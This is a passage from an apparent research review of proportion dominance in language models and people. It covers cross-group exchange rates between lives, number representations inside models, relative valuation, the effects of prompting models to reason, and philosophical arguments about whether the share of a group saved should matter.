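| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but the gaps shrank sharply. The exchange rate depends on (b_Y − b_X)/a, so its drop from 5.9 to 1.4 means that this quantity fell to about a fifth of its former value. A population effect could produce the American rate of 1.7, but it still could not explain the Nigerian rate, because Nigeria has nearly twice as many people as Japan.

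A member of the original team replied that they had intended the model to compare states of the world with an assumed baseline, and that stating the deaths describes different states. The team had also tried adding that the people "would otherwise die", which barely changed the rates. The team member accepted that a model has no single utility function, and added that letting models reason before they answer brings the rates much closer to one. The reply explains why the two wordings can give different results. It also weakens any claim that GPT-4o values an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one, since the size of the gap depends heavily on the wording.

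Mazeika and colleagues list a related limitation in the conference version of the paper. Their prompts set no shared baseline, so a model that already believed cancer had been cured might assign little utility to news of a cure. They found little distortion from this in practice. They also translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors and rephrased the request, and the utilities correlated strongly across versions. But the correlation would stay high even if every gap between groups shrank by the same factor, so it does not rule out the critic's result.

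Stating the number of deaths tells the model how many people are at risk, but it does not show whether the model values lives saved in relative or absolute terms. In the example, 1,100 people are at risk whichever option the model chooses, so N is the same on both sides and cancels out under the absolute, mixed and proportional rules.

Adding more deaths to one option would not isolate a reference-group effect. A model might prefer "500 saved and 100 die" to "500 saved and 9,500 die" only because fewer people die. A better prompt would describe two towns, one with 600 patients and the other with 10,000, and enough medicine to save 500 people in only one of them. Either way, 500 people survive and 10,100 die, and only the share of the town's patients who are saved differs. A preference for the smaller town would then be a reference-group effect.

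### Whether the utilities affect effort

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they choose over others. They asked seven models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese passages into English. The prompt described each task as a competition and said that if the text won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. That outcome came from the top third of the model's utility ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the two texts without knowing which outcome had been offered for each.

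The judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons. In the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is no better than chance. Larger gaps in utility did not raise this rate, and a prompt that offered to save 1,000 lives produced no better writing than one that offered nothing. Letting the models reason before they wrote made no difference.

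The researchers ran other comparisons to check that the judges could detect better work. When the prompt urged the model to make its best effort, its text won 76.8% of the time. When the prompt called the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled", its text won 61.2% of the time. When success would fund something harmful, the text won only 40.5% of the time against a version with no stated outcome, even with refusals excluded. So the models could write better or worse, and some stated consequences changed their writing, but a highly ranked outcome did not lead them to write better.

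Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models, when asked open questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, chose the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Their utilities thus carry over from "A" or "B" answers to free text, but Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that they do not carry over to effort, which limits what the fitted curves mean. A reference-group effect could still lead to deaths when a model allocates medicine or ranks aid projects, because the choice itself is what matters there. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models available, and the models they did test may not have treated a competition run by an unnamed sponsor as real.

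### Ratings of money in pounds and per cent

Utilities estimated from paired choices always involve a comparison. Marks and Vollberg's study of feelings about money, discussed earlier for its context effect, shows how different a model's value curve can look without a comparison. When nine instruction-tuned models rated each win or loss in its own prompt, the exponents of their curves ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, so a tenfold increase in the amount multiplied the rating by between 1.02 and 2.3. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest exponent and gave nearly the same rating to every win.

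When the same models chose between a gamble and a certain sum, most of their choices tracked the amounts closely. Five of the nine models took the gamble in at least 94% of the cases where it had the higher expected value, and in at most 10% of the cases where it had the lower. A model can therefore have a flat curve in separate ratings and still respond to size when it makes a decision. The choice curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted also flatten, but they measure something different from these rating curves, so the exponent of one should not be used in place of the other.

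A second experiment by Marks and Vollberg bears more directly on proportions. They used the same 20 numbers, from 0.2 to 12, but as percentage changes in the price of a stock. A percentage gain, like the percentage of patients saved, is already a share of a starting amount. If models judged value by shares, they might rate a 10% rise about ten times as highly as a 1% rise. When the models rated changes one at a time, the 10% rise came out only 1.8 to 2.7 times as high, with exponents of 0.26 to 0.43. The table compares the two experiments for gpt-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, the two models that took part in every version.

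| What the model saw | Exponent for pounds | Exponent for percentages |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome per prompt | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.26 to 0.43 |
| One outcome, with its own earlier ratings | 0.34 to 0.56 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| All outcomes in one prompt | 0.87 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

Percentages followed the same pattern as pounds, so the change came from being able to compare amounts. A model may judge an amount relative to the other amounts in the prompt, which is different from judging a rescue relative to the number at risk (N). Researchers who show a model several rescues side by side could mistake one effect for the other unless they vary N separately.

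The stock experiment has the same gap as the exchange rates. It does not state how much the owner had invested, so a 10% gain could be £10 or £10,000, and we cannot tell from the ratings whether the model responds to the percentage or to an amount it assumes. A version with lives would have to vary the number saved and the number at risk separately, as the grid of prompts does. Asking for each rating in a separate prompt, and then for all of them together, would show whether a model that seems to respond to proportions in one format also does so in the other.

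## Where sensitivity to proportions in a model could come from

In Marks and Vollberg's study, how strongly a model responded to size depended on the rest of the prompt, and the same may be true of its response to proportions. A model's sensitivity to proportions could come from human writing it learned to imitate, from the way it stores numbers, from a habit of judging each quantity against others in the prompt, or from later training and reasoning. Most of the evidence concerns lotteries, slot machines and charitable gifts. None of these studies varied the number of lives at risk while holding the number saved constant, so applying their findings to rescues is an inference.

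### Copying what people choose

If a model was trained on a large part of the internet, its training data probably includes the refugee camp and anthrax scenarios, along with papers that report how people answered. If the model imitates those answers, it should favour the higher share, especially when a prompt closely resembles a published question.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B copy human preferences described in a prompt. They ran each model 100 times per condition. In one experiment, the prompt described two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that trade one for one, and added that people prefer, for instance, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas. The model then chose between a guaranteed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the guaranteed sum was 10, equal in value to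 the lottery, 37.5% of the runs followed the human preference by taking the sum in the favoured currency but not in the other. When the guaranteed sum was 5, 17.0% did.

Another experiment removed any reason to copy by telling the models that people prefer 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, which anyone would if the currencies were equal. The models still favoured the currency that people had chosen, with an effect size d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers) of 0.72. The paper gives both 0.61 and 0.82 for the earlier experiment, so the two effects were similar in size. In every run, GPT-4o inferred from these choices that people liked one currency more.

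The remaining experiments dealt with loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. It is usually measured by λ, which is 2 when a loss counts twice as much as a gain. The models read about an invented experiment in which people had mostly avoided or mostly accepted coin tosses that could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. GPT-4o's own λ averaged about 1.24 after it read about cautious people and 1.07 after it read about bold ones. Qwen's averaged 1.74 and 0.93. It made almost no difference whether the invented experiment had 10,583 participants or 43.

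The models also read abstracts of real meta-analyses of loss aversion. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after an abstract that put people's λ at 1.96, and 1.04 after one that put it at 1.07. Qwen's λ differed much less, at 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers about a bias can become self-fulfilling prophecies. But this prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that adopted the reported λ may have just been following instructions.

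The condition without an abstract is more informative about training. GPT-4o's training data presumably included many papers on loss aversion, and the 150 studies behind the figure of 1.96 are a large part of that literature. Yet GPT-4o's λ without an abstract was only 1.09, and Qwen leaned slightly towards taking risks. Reports in the prompt therefore moved the models far more than reports in the training data seem to have. Similarly, a model trained on papers about proportion dominance won't necessarily show it, although a prompt describing the effect might produce it.

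Knowing that an effect is a bias doesn't seem to help models avoid it much. In one of Raiyan's experiments, models correctly described the identifiable victim effect in 94.5% of answers when asked about it directly. Explaining the effect in a paragraph before the donation request left gifts to the named child unchanged but reduced gifts to the crowd (d = −0.19), so the gap widened from 36 to 54 cents.

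In the currency experiment, copying weakened when it was expensive. If the same holds for lives, a model should copy the human preference for saving a higher share of a group when both rescues save the same number of people, and copy it less when the higher share means fewer survivors. People show this pattern too, and so would a model that counts lives and uses percentages only to break ties. The pattern therefore can't show that a model is imitating people.

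A better sign of imitation is a difference between a model's answers to familiar and unfamiliar questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new preregistered studies on people from the *Twin-2K-500* sample and on their digital twins. The twins, built mainly on GPT-4.1, showed a strong default effect, a tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment from 2003 but not in a newly designed scenario. Peng and colleagues suspect leakage, meaning that the published result was in the model's training data. This is plausible, though the two scenarios may also have differed in ways other than how well known they were.

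For lives, the comparison can be cleaner because the numbers can change while the ratios stay the same. The 4,500 refugees saved out of 11,000 or 250,000 could become 3,400 miners saved out of 8,300 or 188,600, which keeps both shares almost the same. Under the mixed rule, the two versions should produce the same reference-group effect. If the effect is much larger for the refugees, the model is probably recalling the experiment or reacting to something in the story. A third version with miners and the original numbers would help distinguish these explanations.

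Another check for recitation is to change a classic question so that the remembered answer becomes a bad one. In Bartels' anthrax scenario, one option saves 225 of 300 people and the other saves 230 of 920. Replacing the second with 2,300 of 9,200 keeps its share at 25% but makes it save about ten times as many people as the first. Under the mixed rule, only a model with a β/α above 0.68 would still choose the 225. If a model chooses the 225 in both versions, but its answers to the grid of prompts imply a β/α of 0.2, it is probably reciting. These checks would not catch a model that recognises the type of question and recalls how people answer it.

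### Storing numbers on a compressed scale

A more basic possible source than imitation of people is the model's internal representation of numbers, which could make it compare numbers by their ratio rather than their difference. As a model reads a prompt, it turns each piece of text into a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state, and revises the list layer by layer. Researchers can compare the distance between the hidden states for 10 and 20 with the distance between those for 500 and 700.

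*Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reduced hidden states to a single line and found that larger numbers sat closer together, much as on the roughly logarithmic "mental number line" that psychologists attribute to people. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, directly measured the distances between representations of 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. At all the later layers, where the main test took place, differences between the numbers' logarithms predicted these distances better than ordinary differences did. At the best layers of Llama, the logarithmic differences explained 83% to 88% of the variation, compared with 14% to 32% for ordinary differences.

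On a logarithmic scale, 100 is as far from 200 as 400 is from 800. Coding numbers this way doesn't by itself produce a reference-group effect, because N would have no effect if a model judged a rescue only by its coded number of survivors. A proportion appears when the model subtracts one coded number from another. Subtracting the code for people at risk from the code for survivors gives ln(s/N). Subtracting the code for deaths with the rescue from the code for deaths without it gives the loss-based rule with a logarithmic v, which also depends only on the share saved. This rule gives 0.526 for the refugee camp of 11,000 and 0.018 for the camp of 250,000, a ratio of 29.

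A compressed scale could also produce the strong form of the effect, in which people choose to save fewer lives in order to save a higher percentage. A Weber fraction is the relative difference needed to tell two quantities apart reliably. Cacioli estimated it at 0.20 for Llama and 0.18 for Qwen, within the usual range for people. In the anthrax scenario, the numbers of survivors, 225 and 230, differ by about 2%, while the percentages saved, 75% and 25%, differ threefold. A model with this level of precision might treat the numbers of survivors as equal and choose by percentage. It should more easily distinguish Erlandsson's four patients from six, because six is 50% more than four.

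But the coarse comparisons appeared only when the quantities came in different forms, such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight". In those questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% when one quantity was 5% larger to 89.2% when it was three times as large. When both were ordinary digits, Llama and Qwen were right 99.9% of the time. Nearly all the proportion questions use digits, so these models could easily have identified 230 as more than 225. If the compressed scale is responsible for the effect, writing the numbers in different forms should strengthen it. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen. Mistral's answers fit ordinary differences better than ratios, and on plain digits it did no better than chance because it favoured one answer position.

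Finding a pattern inside a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. Cacioli altered hidden states along the direction that encodes size and recorded how much the probability of each answer to a comparison changed. In an early layer of Llama, this shifted the probability by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as altering a random direction did. In the later layer where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it had barely more effect than altering a random direction. The method could miss cases where the model uses the number through several directions at once.

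Other researchers have found different codes. Cacioli reports that one team recovered the size of a number best with a linear formula, and argues that this works because a smooth curve is nearly straight over short stretches. Another team found that models store each digit separately. In Cacioli's own data, the number of digits accounted for 8% to 15% of the variation in distances and the logarithm for 55% to 63%. According to Cacioli, *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found that models mix up how close two numbers are in value with how similar they look as strings of characters. This matters for the grid described earlier, where the number at risk goes from 400 to 800 to 8,000 and only the last step adds a digit. A jump in the model's answers at that step could be due to the extra digit, and adding a group of 1,100 next to one of 900 would help to check.

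The logarithmic pattern was as strong in the base version of Llama as in the instruction-tuned one. Cacioli links it to how often numbers occur in text. In half a million web documents, small whole numbers were far more common than large ones, and an encoding that gives common numbers more room is efficient. If this encoding were the main source of sensitivity to proportions, base models should be sensitive to proportions too. But the base Llama couldn't follow the instructions for comparing quantities, so testing this would require the unfinished-questionnaire format.

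Cacioli's evidence stops at 1,000, while the rescue questions involve camps of 250,000. A fixed code for numbers also would not easily explain why Marks and Vollberg's models responded so much more strongly to size when the prompt contained all the amounts. Marks and Vollberg tested different models than Cacioli did, but the change suggests that the surrounding prompt matters at least as much as the code. The missing experiment is to alter the coded size of N inside an open model, leave s unchanged, and check whether the model's rating of the rescue changes.

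### Judging a quantity by its neighbours

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, studied how the surrounding prompt changes the value a model places on an amount. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B, both long since superseded, played eight slot machines arranged in four fixed pairs. The average payoffs in the pairs were $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. After each of 20 choices, the model saw what both machines in the pair had paid. It then chose a machine from each of the 28 possible pairings, without further feedback but with all the earlier payoffs still in the prompt.

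A model that tracks dollar amounts should prefer the $21 machine to the $18 one, but a model that has learned only which machine was better in each pair should prefer the $18 machine, because it was the better of its pair and the $21 machine was the worse of its own. The table shows how often each model chose the machine that paid more when the other machine had been the better of its pair. The $3 columns average three such choices, and the $15 columns show the choice between the $18 and $33 machines.

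| What the prompt added or changed | GPT-4 Turbo, $3 apart | GPT-4 Turbo, $15 apart | Llama-2-70B, $3 apart | Llama-2-70B, $15 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% | 90% | 50% | 87% |
| Asked for feelings about each machine | 26% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Asked for each machine's expected payoff | 92% | 100% | 84% | 97% |
| Stated how much more or less one machine paid than the other | 3% | 63% | 13% | 20% |
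| Listed each payoff on its own line | 82% | 100% | 49% | 87% |

With the plain record, GPT-4 Turbo usually chose the machine that had won its pair when the payoffs were close, and the higher-paying machine when they were far apart. It weighed both the amount and the comparison, much as the mixed rule does with s and N. Llama-2-70B split evenly on the close pairings, showing no clear bias. When the record spelled out the comparisons ("4 dollars more than"), both models were strongly biased toward machines that had won their pairs, and Llama-2-70B chose the $33 machine over the $18 one in only 6 of 30 runs. Asking the models to estimate each machine's payoff nearly eliminated the bias. Habit can't explain the results, because the models saw no record of their own earlier choices.

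A follow-up, *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025), found similar signs of relative valuation across several tasks of this kind and more models. The preprint of that work, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), explains why relative values help within a familiar pair but mislead in a new one. The models' behaviour fitted well with a simple learning formula that converts each payoff to a relative value as it arrives. The study also found preliminary signs of relative valuation in the last hidden layer of a pretrained model that had received no further training, which suggests that the tendency can arise before instruction tuning.

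If a model treats the number at risk as it treated the other machine's payoff, three changes to a rescue prompt should affect the reference-group effect. Writing "41% of the camp" makes the comparison explicit and should increase the effect. Asking for the number of survivors under each programme before the choice should reduce it, as asking for expected payoffs did. Adding a large but irrelevant number might also produce it. For example, a prompt could say that 4,500 of 11,000 refugees will live and that the nearest city, where nobody is in danger, has 250,000 people. If mentioning the city's population lowered the rating, the model would be judging the rescue against whatever number appears nearby in the prompt, and the effect would have little to do with the people left unsaved.

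The analogy is weak in one respect, because the other machine was an alternative the model could have chosen, whereas the people at risk are part of the description of a single rescue. Relative valuation in models also doesn't extend to every kind of comparison. Peng and colleagues found that their twins didn't show two well-known human effects in which an option's value depends on its neighbours: the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular, and the compromise effect, in which people favour an option in the middle.

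### Later training and reasoning

Mata found that people's willingness to save fewer lives for a higher percentage saved is associated with faster answers and lower scores on tests of reflection. Mata found no such link for the preference for a higher percentage when both rescues save the same number of lives. If models work the same way, reasoning before they answer should reduce the first preference, but not necessarily the second.

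Raiyan's sixth experiment is the closest test of the effect of reasoning, although it measures the preference for a named child over millions described by statistics. The models received either no instruction to reason or one of three prompts. The standard prompt asked them to think step by step about the situation and the effective use of charity, the empathetic one about the victims' suffering, and the utilitarian one about lives saved per dollar. The table gives average gifts out of $5 across 8,238 answers.

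| Instruction | Named child | Millions in need | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Standard | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Empathetic | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised the gift to the named child and left the gift to the millions almost unchanged, which nearly tripled the effect. Raiyan had expected the opposite, and proposes that each emotional sentence a model writes makes another more likely, but has yet to check this against the reasoning the models produced. The utilitarian instruction removed the gap mainly by raising the gift to the millions by 40 cents. It also told the models which standard to apply, so its success shows that they can follow a rule about lives per dollar, but is weaker evidence about whether they would find that rule by thinking longer.

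Models differed widely around these averages. Under the standard instruction, LLaMA 3 70B had a d of 6.37 because it gave the named child $5 virtually every time, so there was almost no spread to divide by. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a d of −1.10, meaning it gave more to the millions. The printed answer format for these experiments puts the donation before the explanation. If the instruction to reason didn't override that order, some models may have named a sum before writing any reasoning, and the instruction would then have affected the donation only as extra wording in the prompt.

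Comparisons between models give mixed evidence about what later training does. Without an instruction to reason, DeepSeek-V3 favoured the named child (d = 0.75), while DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason before answering, favoured the millions (d = −0.43). GPT-5.2 favoured the millions more strongly (d = −0.85). But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, which are also recent flagship models, strongly favoured the child (d = 1.00 and d = 1.56).

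Raiyan argues that training on human feedback amplifies the effect, based mainly on LLaMA 3 70B, whose d was 0.47 in its base version and 1.38 in its instruction-tuned version. The gap in dollars grew only from 86 to 99 cents, and most of the rise in d comes from the tuned model's more uniform answers. But the tuned model already gave the child the $5 maximum, so a ceiling effect may hide a larger gap.

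Peng and colleagues report a tendency in the other direction, which they call hyper-rationality. Their twins had more factual knowledge than the people they imitated and more often gave the answer that a careful calculation would give. This may come from training that rewards correct answers. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the same model without a profile (an average difference of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people (0.252). A twin's response to a percentage may therefore reveal quite a lot about the underlying model.

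If models are hyper-rational, they should give up lives for a better percentage less often than people do, at least in unfamiliar questions. Not all models fit this pattern, though, since nearly all the Gemma and Qwen twins in Zhang and Ma's study chose the tray of marbles with the worse odds. Seemingly careful reasoning could also lead a model to choose the higher share of lives saved over the larger number. In the refugee camp question, for example, it might decide that a small programme in a huge camp will fail.

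An experiment on reasoning should therefore vary what the model reasons about as well as whether it reasons. The grid of prompts could run under four conditions: no reasoning, a plain request to think step by step, a request to compare the numbers saved, and a request to compare the shares saved. For models that reason by default, the first condition would need a setting that turns reasoning off. If the plain request lowered β/α, that would support the idea that the effect comes from haste. If only the request to compare numbers lowered it, and the request to compare shares raised it, reasoning would mainly be strengthening whichever standard the prompt suggested.

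## When the proportion saved is a good reason

If reasoning mainly strengthens whichever standard a prompt suggests, it matters which standard is right. Favouring the rescue that saves a higher share of the people at risk is a mistake only if the share itself is no reason to prefer a rescue. Several psychologists who study the effect think it is no reason. But a high share can come with something that does matter, such as better odds of success, and test questions differ in whether they rule that out.

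### Counting each life once

Someone who will die of anthrax without treatment has as much to lose in a city with 299 other victims as in one with 919. According to the argument against proportions, saving that person should therefore have the same value in both cities. If the value of a rescue is the sum of these equal values, saving 225 of 300 people is worse than saving 230 of 920, because five fewer people are saved. Bartels, who used this problem, calls the deaths that result from such choices needless.

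*A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking* (Bartels and Burnett, 2011) links the argument to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. A utilitarian adds up welfare person by person and counts everyone equally, so a city has no value beyond that of the people in it. The argument doesn't require full utilitarianism, though. The philosopher Derek Parfit holds that on any plausible moral theory we should sometimes do what benefits people most, and a choice between two groups of strangers looks like a clear case.

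Baron suggests that people go wrong because they confuse proportions with differences, as children, adults and the news media do with other quantities. In medicine, a drug that halves a 2 in 1,000 risk of death prevents one death per thousand patients, while one that halves a 200 in 1,000 risk prevents a hundred. Jäntgen (2023) argues in *How to Measure Effect Sizes for Rational Decision Making* that absolute measures of a treatment's effect inform rational choices at least as well as relative ones.

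Confusion can't fully explain proportion dominance, as Bartels and Burnett point out. Some people still lean towards saving the larger share when they can see both numbers, and on reflection they don't consistently endorse counting lives alone.

### Futility and small effects

Unger (1996) examines a related mistake in *Living High and Letting Die*. Most people condemn a driver who refuses to take an injured stranger to hospital, so that the stranger loses a leg, but excuse someone who ignores a request to send $100 to UNICEF. Unger attributes this difference to "futility thinking". We first see a strong reason to help people in great need, but we also know that most of them will suffer whatever we do, so we picture them as an overwhelming mass. Helping a few then seems like taking a drop from a sea, and we conclude that we have no strong reason to help.

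He replies that the injured stranger also belongs to the mass. Many people will still have infected legs after the stranger recovers, and each child UNICEF could save is also a single individual. We can describe the same facts with a reference group of one person or of millions, and the choice of description shouldn't change how strong the reason to help is.

Unger also imagines a world in which almost everyone lives decently, except for a newly discovered village where ten people are about to die. He reports that most people approve of taking a million dollars from a billionaire to save those ten, but disapprove of taking a billionaire's money in the actual world to help prevent 10,000 deaths. He gives no counts of these reactions. The size of the surrounding need may also not explain all of the difference, because a newly discovered village is more vivid than a crowd of distant strangers.

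Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considers benefits that really are tiny. In his example, a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in a desert. A thousand other people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart, to be shared equally among the men. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. If unnoticeable benefits counted for nothing, most of the donors would have no reason to pour, even though their pints together would relieve severe thirst. Parfit concludes that we should not ignore such effects.

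Philosophers disagree about why this is so. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts the conclusion but finds Parfit's three main arguments highly questionable. In the draft *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit withdrew his claim that we sometimes need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. The dispute matters little for rescues, because a refugee who survives cholera in a camp of 250,000 has received a life rather than a thousandth of a pint of water, and that benefit is small only relative to everyone else's need.

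Parfit also shows how a share can mislead a rescuer. Four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people alone. If each rescuer gets credit for an equal share of the lives saved, joining counts as saving 20 people, which is more than ten. But the miners will survive without the fifth rescuer, so joining lets ten people die. This is a share of the credit, not of the people at risk, but the rescuer can avoid both mistakes by comparing who lives under each option.

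### Figures that move together

Bartels and Burnett suspected that people weigh proportions more when they picture those at risk as a group than when they picture individuals. They showed 30 students five rescue problems on a screen, two about human lives and three about things such as otters and tuna. A grey figure stood for each person or item at risk. For some students the figures came in separately from different directions, and for others they moved in together. All the students then saw the same rows of figures, with those a rescue programme would save in colour.

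On a scale from 0 (full preference for saving the greater number) to 1 (full preference for saving the greater share), students who saw the figures move together averaged 0.56 and the others averaged 0.34. For the anthrax problem, the averages were 0.61 and 0.35. In a second experiment, 50 students rated the moral status of each choice. The combined scale ran from −100 (saving the greater number is obligatory) to +100 (saving the greater share is obligatory). The average was +9 when the figures moved together and −13 when they moved separately. The display most influenced students who said the issue was close to their core moral convictions.

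These samples are small, and both differences are barely statistically significant. If the differences are real, they count against treating the students' preference for the share as a considered judgment, since the movement did not affect who would live. The display had a similar effect on the problem about tuna, which weakens the possible defence that marching figures suggest a community, whose loss may be worse than the loss of the same number of strangers.

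### What a high share can be evidence for

The best defence of proportions treats the share saved as a sign of whether a plan will work, not as a reason to value a life more in a small group. A plan that leaves 690 of 920 people to die may look like it is failing, and real programmes often save fewer people than they promise. Someone who counts only lives should then multiply each promised number by the chance of achieving it. In the anthrax problem, saving the 225 becomes the better choice if the programme for the larger city is only about 2% less likely to succeed. The threshold is 9% in Mata's fire-engine problem, which compares saving 10 of 10 with saving 11 of 100, and a third in Erlandsson's comparison of four patients with six.

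Doubt about success can therefore justify choosing the higher share much more easily in the anthrax problem than in Erlandsson's. When both rescues are meant to save the same number, as in the refugee camps or the highway interchange, any such doubt is enough. But doubt can also favour the larger group. A rescue meant to save 10 of 10 people falls short if one of them dies early, while one meant to save 10 of 100 can help one of the other 90 instead. None of this applies if the question states that the outcomes are certain and the reader believes it. A small chance of success should also not be treated as zero. Parfit's example is a nuclear engineer who would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

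Saving everyone can also end a problem such as a contagious disease, which can spread again if it survives in a few people. Curing the last cases therefore protects everyone who would have caught it later. Unger quotes a 1995 estimate that the United States was spending $270 million a year on polio vaccination at home, and that about half that sum could eliminate the disease worldwide within five years. The forecast was far too hopeful, but the reasoning is sound and fits an absolute value function, provided that s includes the people saved in future.

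This reason can't support saving 225 of 300 people, because 75 still die and anthrax in one city is not a disease about to disappear. It doesn't support the full rescue at the interchange either, since both safety programmes prevent 25 deaths a year. Unger mentions the last few people who will ever be at risk from a disease that doesn't spread. They move us more than the same number of people with a common illness, although saving them does no more good.

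Fairness is harder to settle. Bartels sets it aside, saying that the right answer is hard to determine when a policy debate involves political attitudes and perceptions of fairness, and that he meant his own problems to be simpler. Suppose one poison kills ten people a year among a factory's 1,000 workers, and another kills ten a year among a million residents. Each worker's risk is a thousand times higher than each resident's. Protecting the workers first saves no more lives, but it helps people who face an unusually high risk.

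That argument works only if N is the number of people exposed to a danger. In the anthrax problem, N is the number who will die without treatment, so everyone in both cities faces the same risk. If the 1,220 victims didn't know which city they were in, each would have an 18.4% chance of survival under the plan that saves 225 and 18.9% under the plan that saves 230, so all of them should want the second. Fairness could support the interchange programme if regular users of that road face a higher risk than other drivers. But it can't explain why Jenni and Loewenstein's respondents cared more about two deaths at an intersection when they read that these were two of four deaths than when they read that they were two of 1,700, because the same pedestrians were in danger in every version.

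### Deaths in small and large countries

The remaining reason is that a group can matter to its members. If ten people die in a tiny village, almost every survivor has lost someone. Mata and Vaz (2026), in *One life of ours equals X lives of theirs*, asked 200 online participants about a disaster that kills ten people in each of two villages, one four or eight times the size of the other. Participants rated where people would suffer more, which case was more tragic and which was the greater loss, on a scale from 1 to 9 where 5 meant equal and 9 meant the smaller village. The answers averaged 6.18 when the larger village was four times the size and 6.38 when it was eight times. About 70% of participants leaned towards the smaller village, and between 20.5% and 24% were exactly neutral.

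The question about suffering has a plausible factual answer, since people in a small village are more likely to know the dead. Mata and Vaz averaged it with the other two, so the result doesn't separate concern for the survivors from a belief that the deaths themselves matter more. Participants also read in the questions that ten deaths were a larger proportion of the smaller village, which may have prompted them to think in proportions.

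In a second study, 128 American students said how many deaths in a larger country would be as tragic as one death in a country with a quarter of the population. The proportion who gave a number above one was 53.5% when the United States was the smaller country, 41.5% when it was neither, and 29.5% when it was the larger. The gap between the first and last figures, based on 87 students, suggests that some people use proportions to defend a preference for their own country, since population, if it were a good reason, would apply in both directions. Still, nearly a third of the students in the last group used population against their own country.

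A third study described two invented countries at war, one four times as large as the other. The 183 participants agreed more strongly that one life in the smaller country was worth several in the larger when the larger country was the aggressor (0.22 on a standardised scale) than when both were victims of a third country (−0.22). Participants may have valued the aggressor's citizens less, so this difference may have little to do with population. Participants also accepted proportional thinking more for thousands of deaths (0.08) than for single deaths (−0.08), although the ratio was one to four in both cases.

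Concern for a community could explain this last result, since thousands of deaths may damage a small country in a way that one death can't. It could also justify extra help for a village or a small refugee camp whose residents depend on one another. But it can't justify trading one life for four between countries of millions, or favouring a small group of patients or drivers who have never met.

### Removing the reasons and putting them back

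The earlier prompt described two towns, with 600 and 10,000 patients, and enough medicine to save 500 people in one of them. If it also stated that the medicine always works, that the patients are strangers to one another, that the disease doesn't spread and that it strikes the same fraction of residents in each town, none of the four reasons would support a consistent preference for the smaller group of patients. Choosing the smaller group doesn't reduce the number of lives saved in this prompt, so in a second version the medicine should save either 490 people in the smaller group or 500 in the larger one.

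The researcher can then add reasons to choose the town with 10,000 patients, one at a time. A model that uses proportions as evidence should shift towards that town, while one that simply favors high percentages should keep choosing the other.

| Reason | Sentence that favours the town with 10,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Better odds | "The medicine always works there, but it fails half the time in the other town." |
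| Community | "The 500 people saved there all come from one village and will return to it." |
| Ending a problem | "The disease is contagious, and treating 500 people will stop it there but not in the other town." |
| Fairness | "The disease strikes one resident in ten there and one in a thousand in the other town." |

Each sentence would replace the statement it contradicts in the original prompt. The fairness sentence is the least clear test, because concentrated risk may not matter when every patient will otherwise die.

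### People's answers and the answers they endorse

In *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, Baron (1997) reviews surveys that ask what public goods are worth. He calls a measure biased if, given its purpose, the answers ignore something that should affect them or respond to something that should not. He is writing about people, but the condition about purpose also applies to models. A digital twin is supposed to predict what a person will say, so it should reproduce that person's tendency to be swayed by percentages. A model that helps an aid agency allocate medicine has a different purpose, and the same tendency there could lead to avoidable deaths.

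For the second purpose, the obvious target is what people endorse on reflection, but reflection doesn't give a single answer. Bartels' students, asked to reflect, gave more weight to the number than to the share without dismissing the share. Answers also depend on the format of the question. In one study that Baron reviews, people chose the safety programme that saved more lives, but when asked to name a price, many refused to pay its extra cost. In another, people would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. A policy based on those prices would value each injury prevented by the better device at 40% as much as one prevented by the other.

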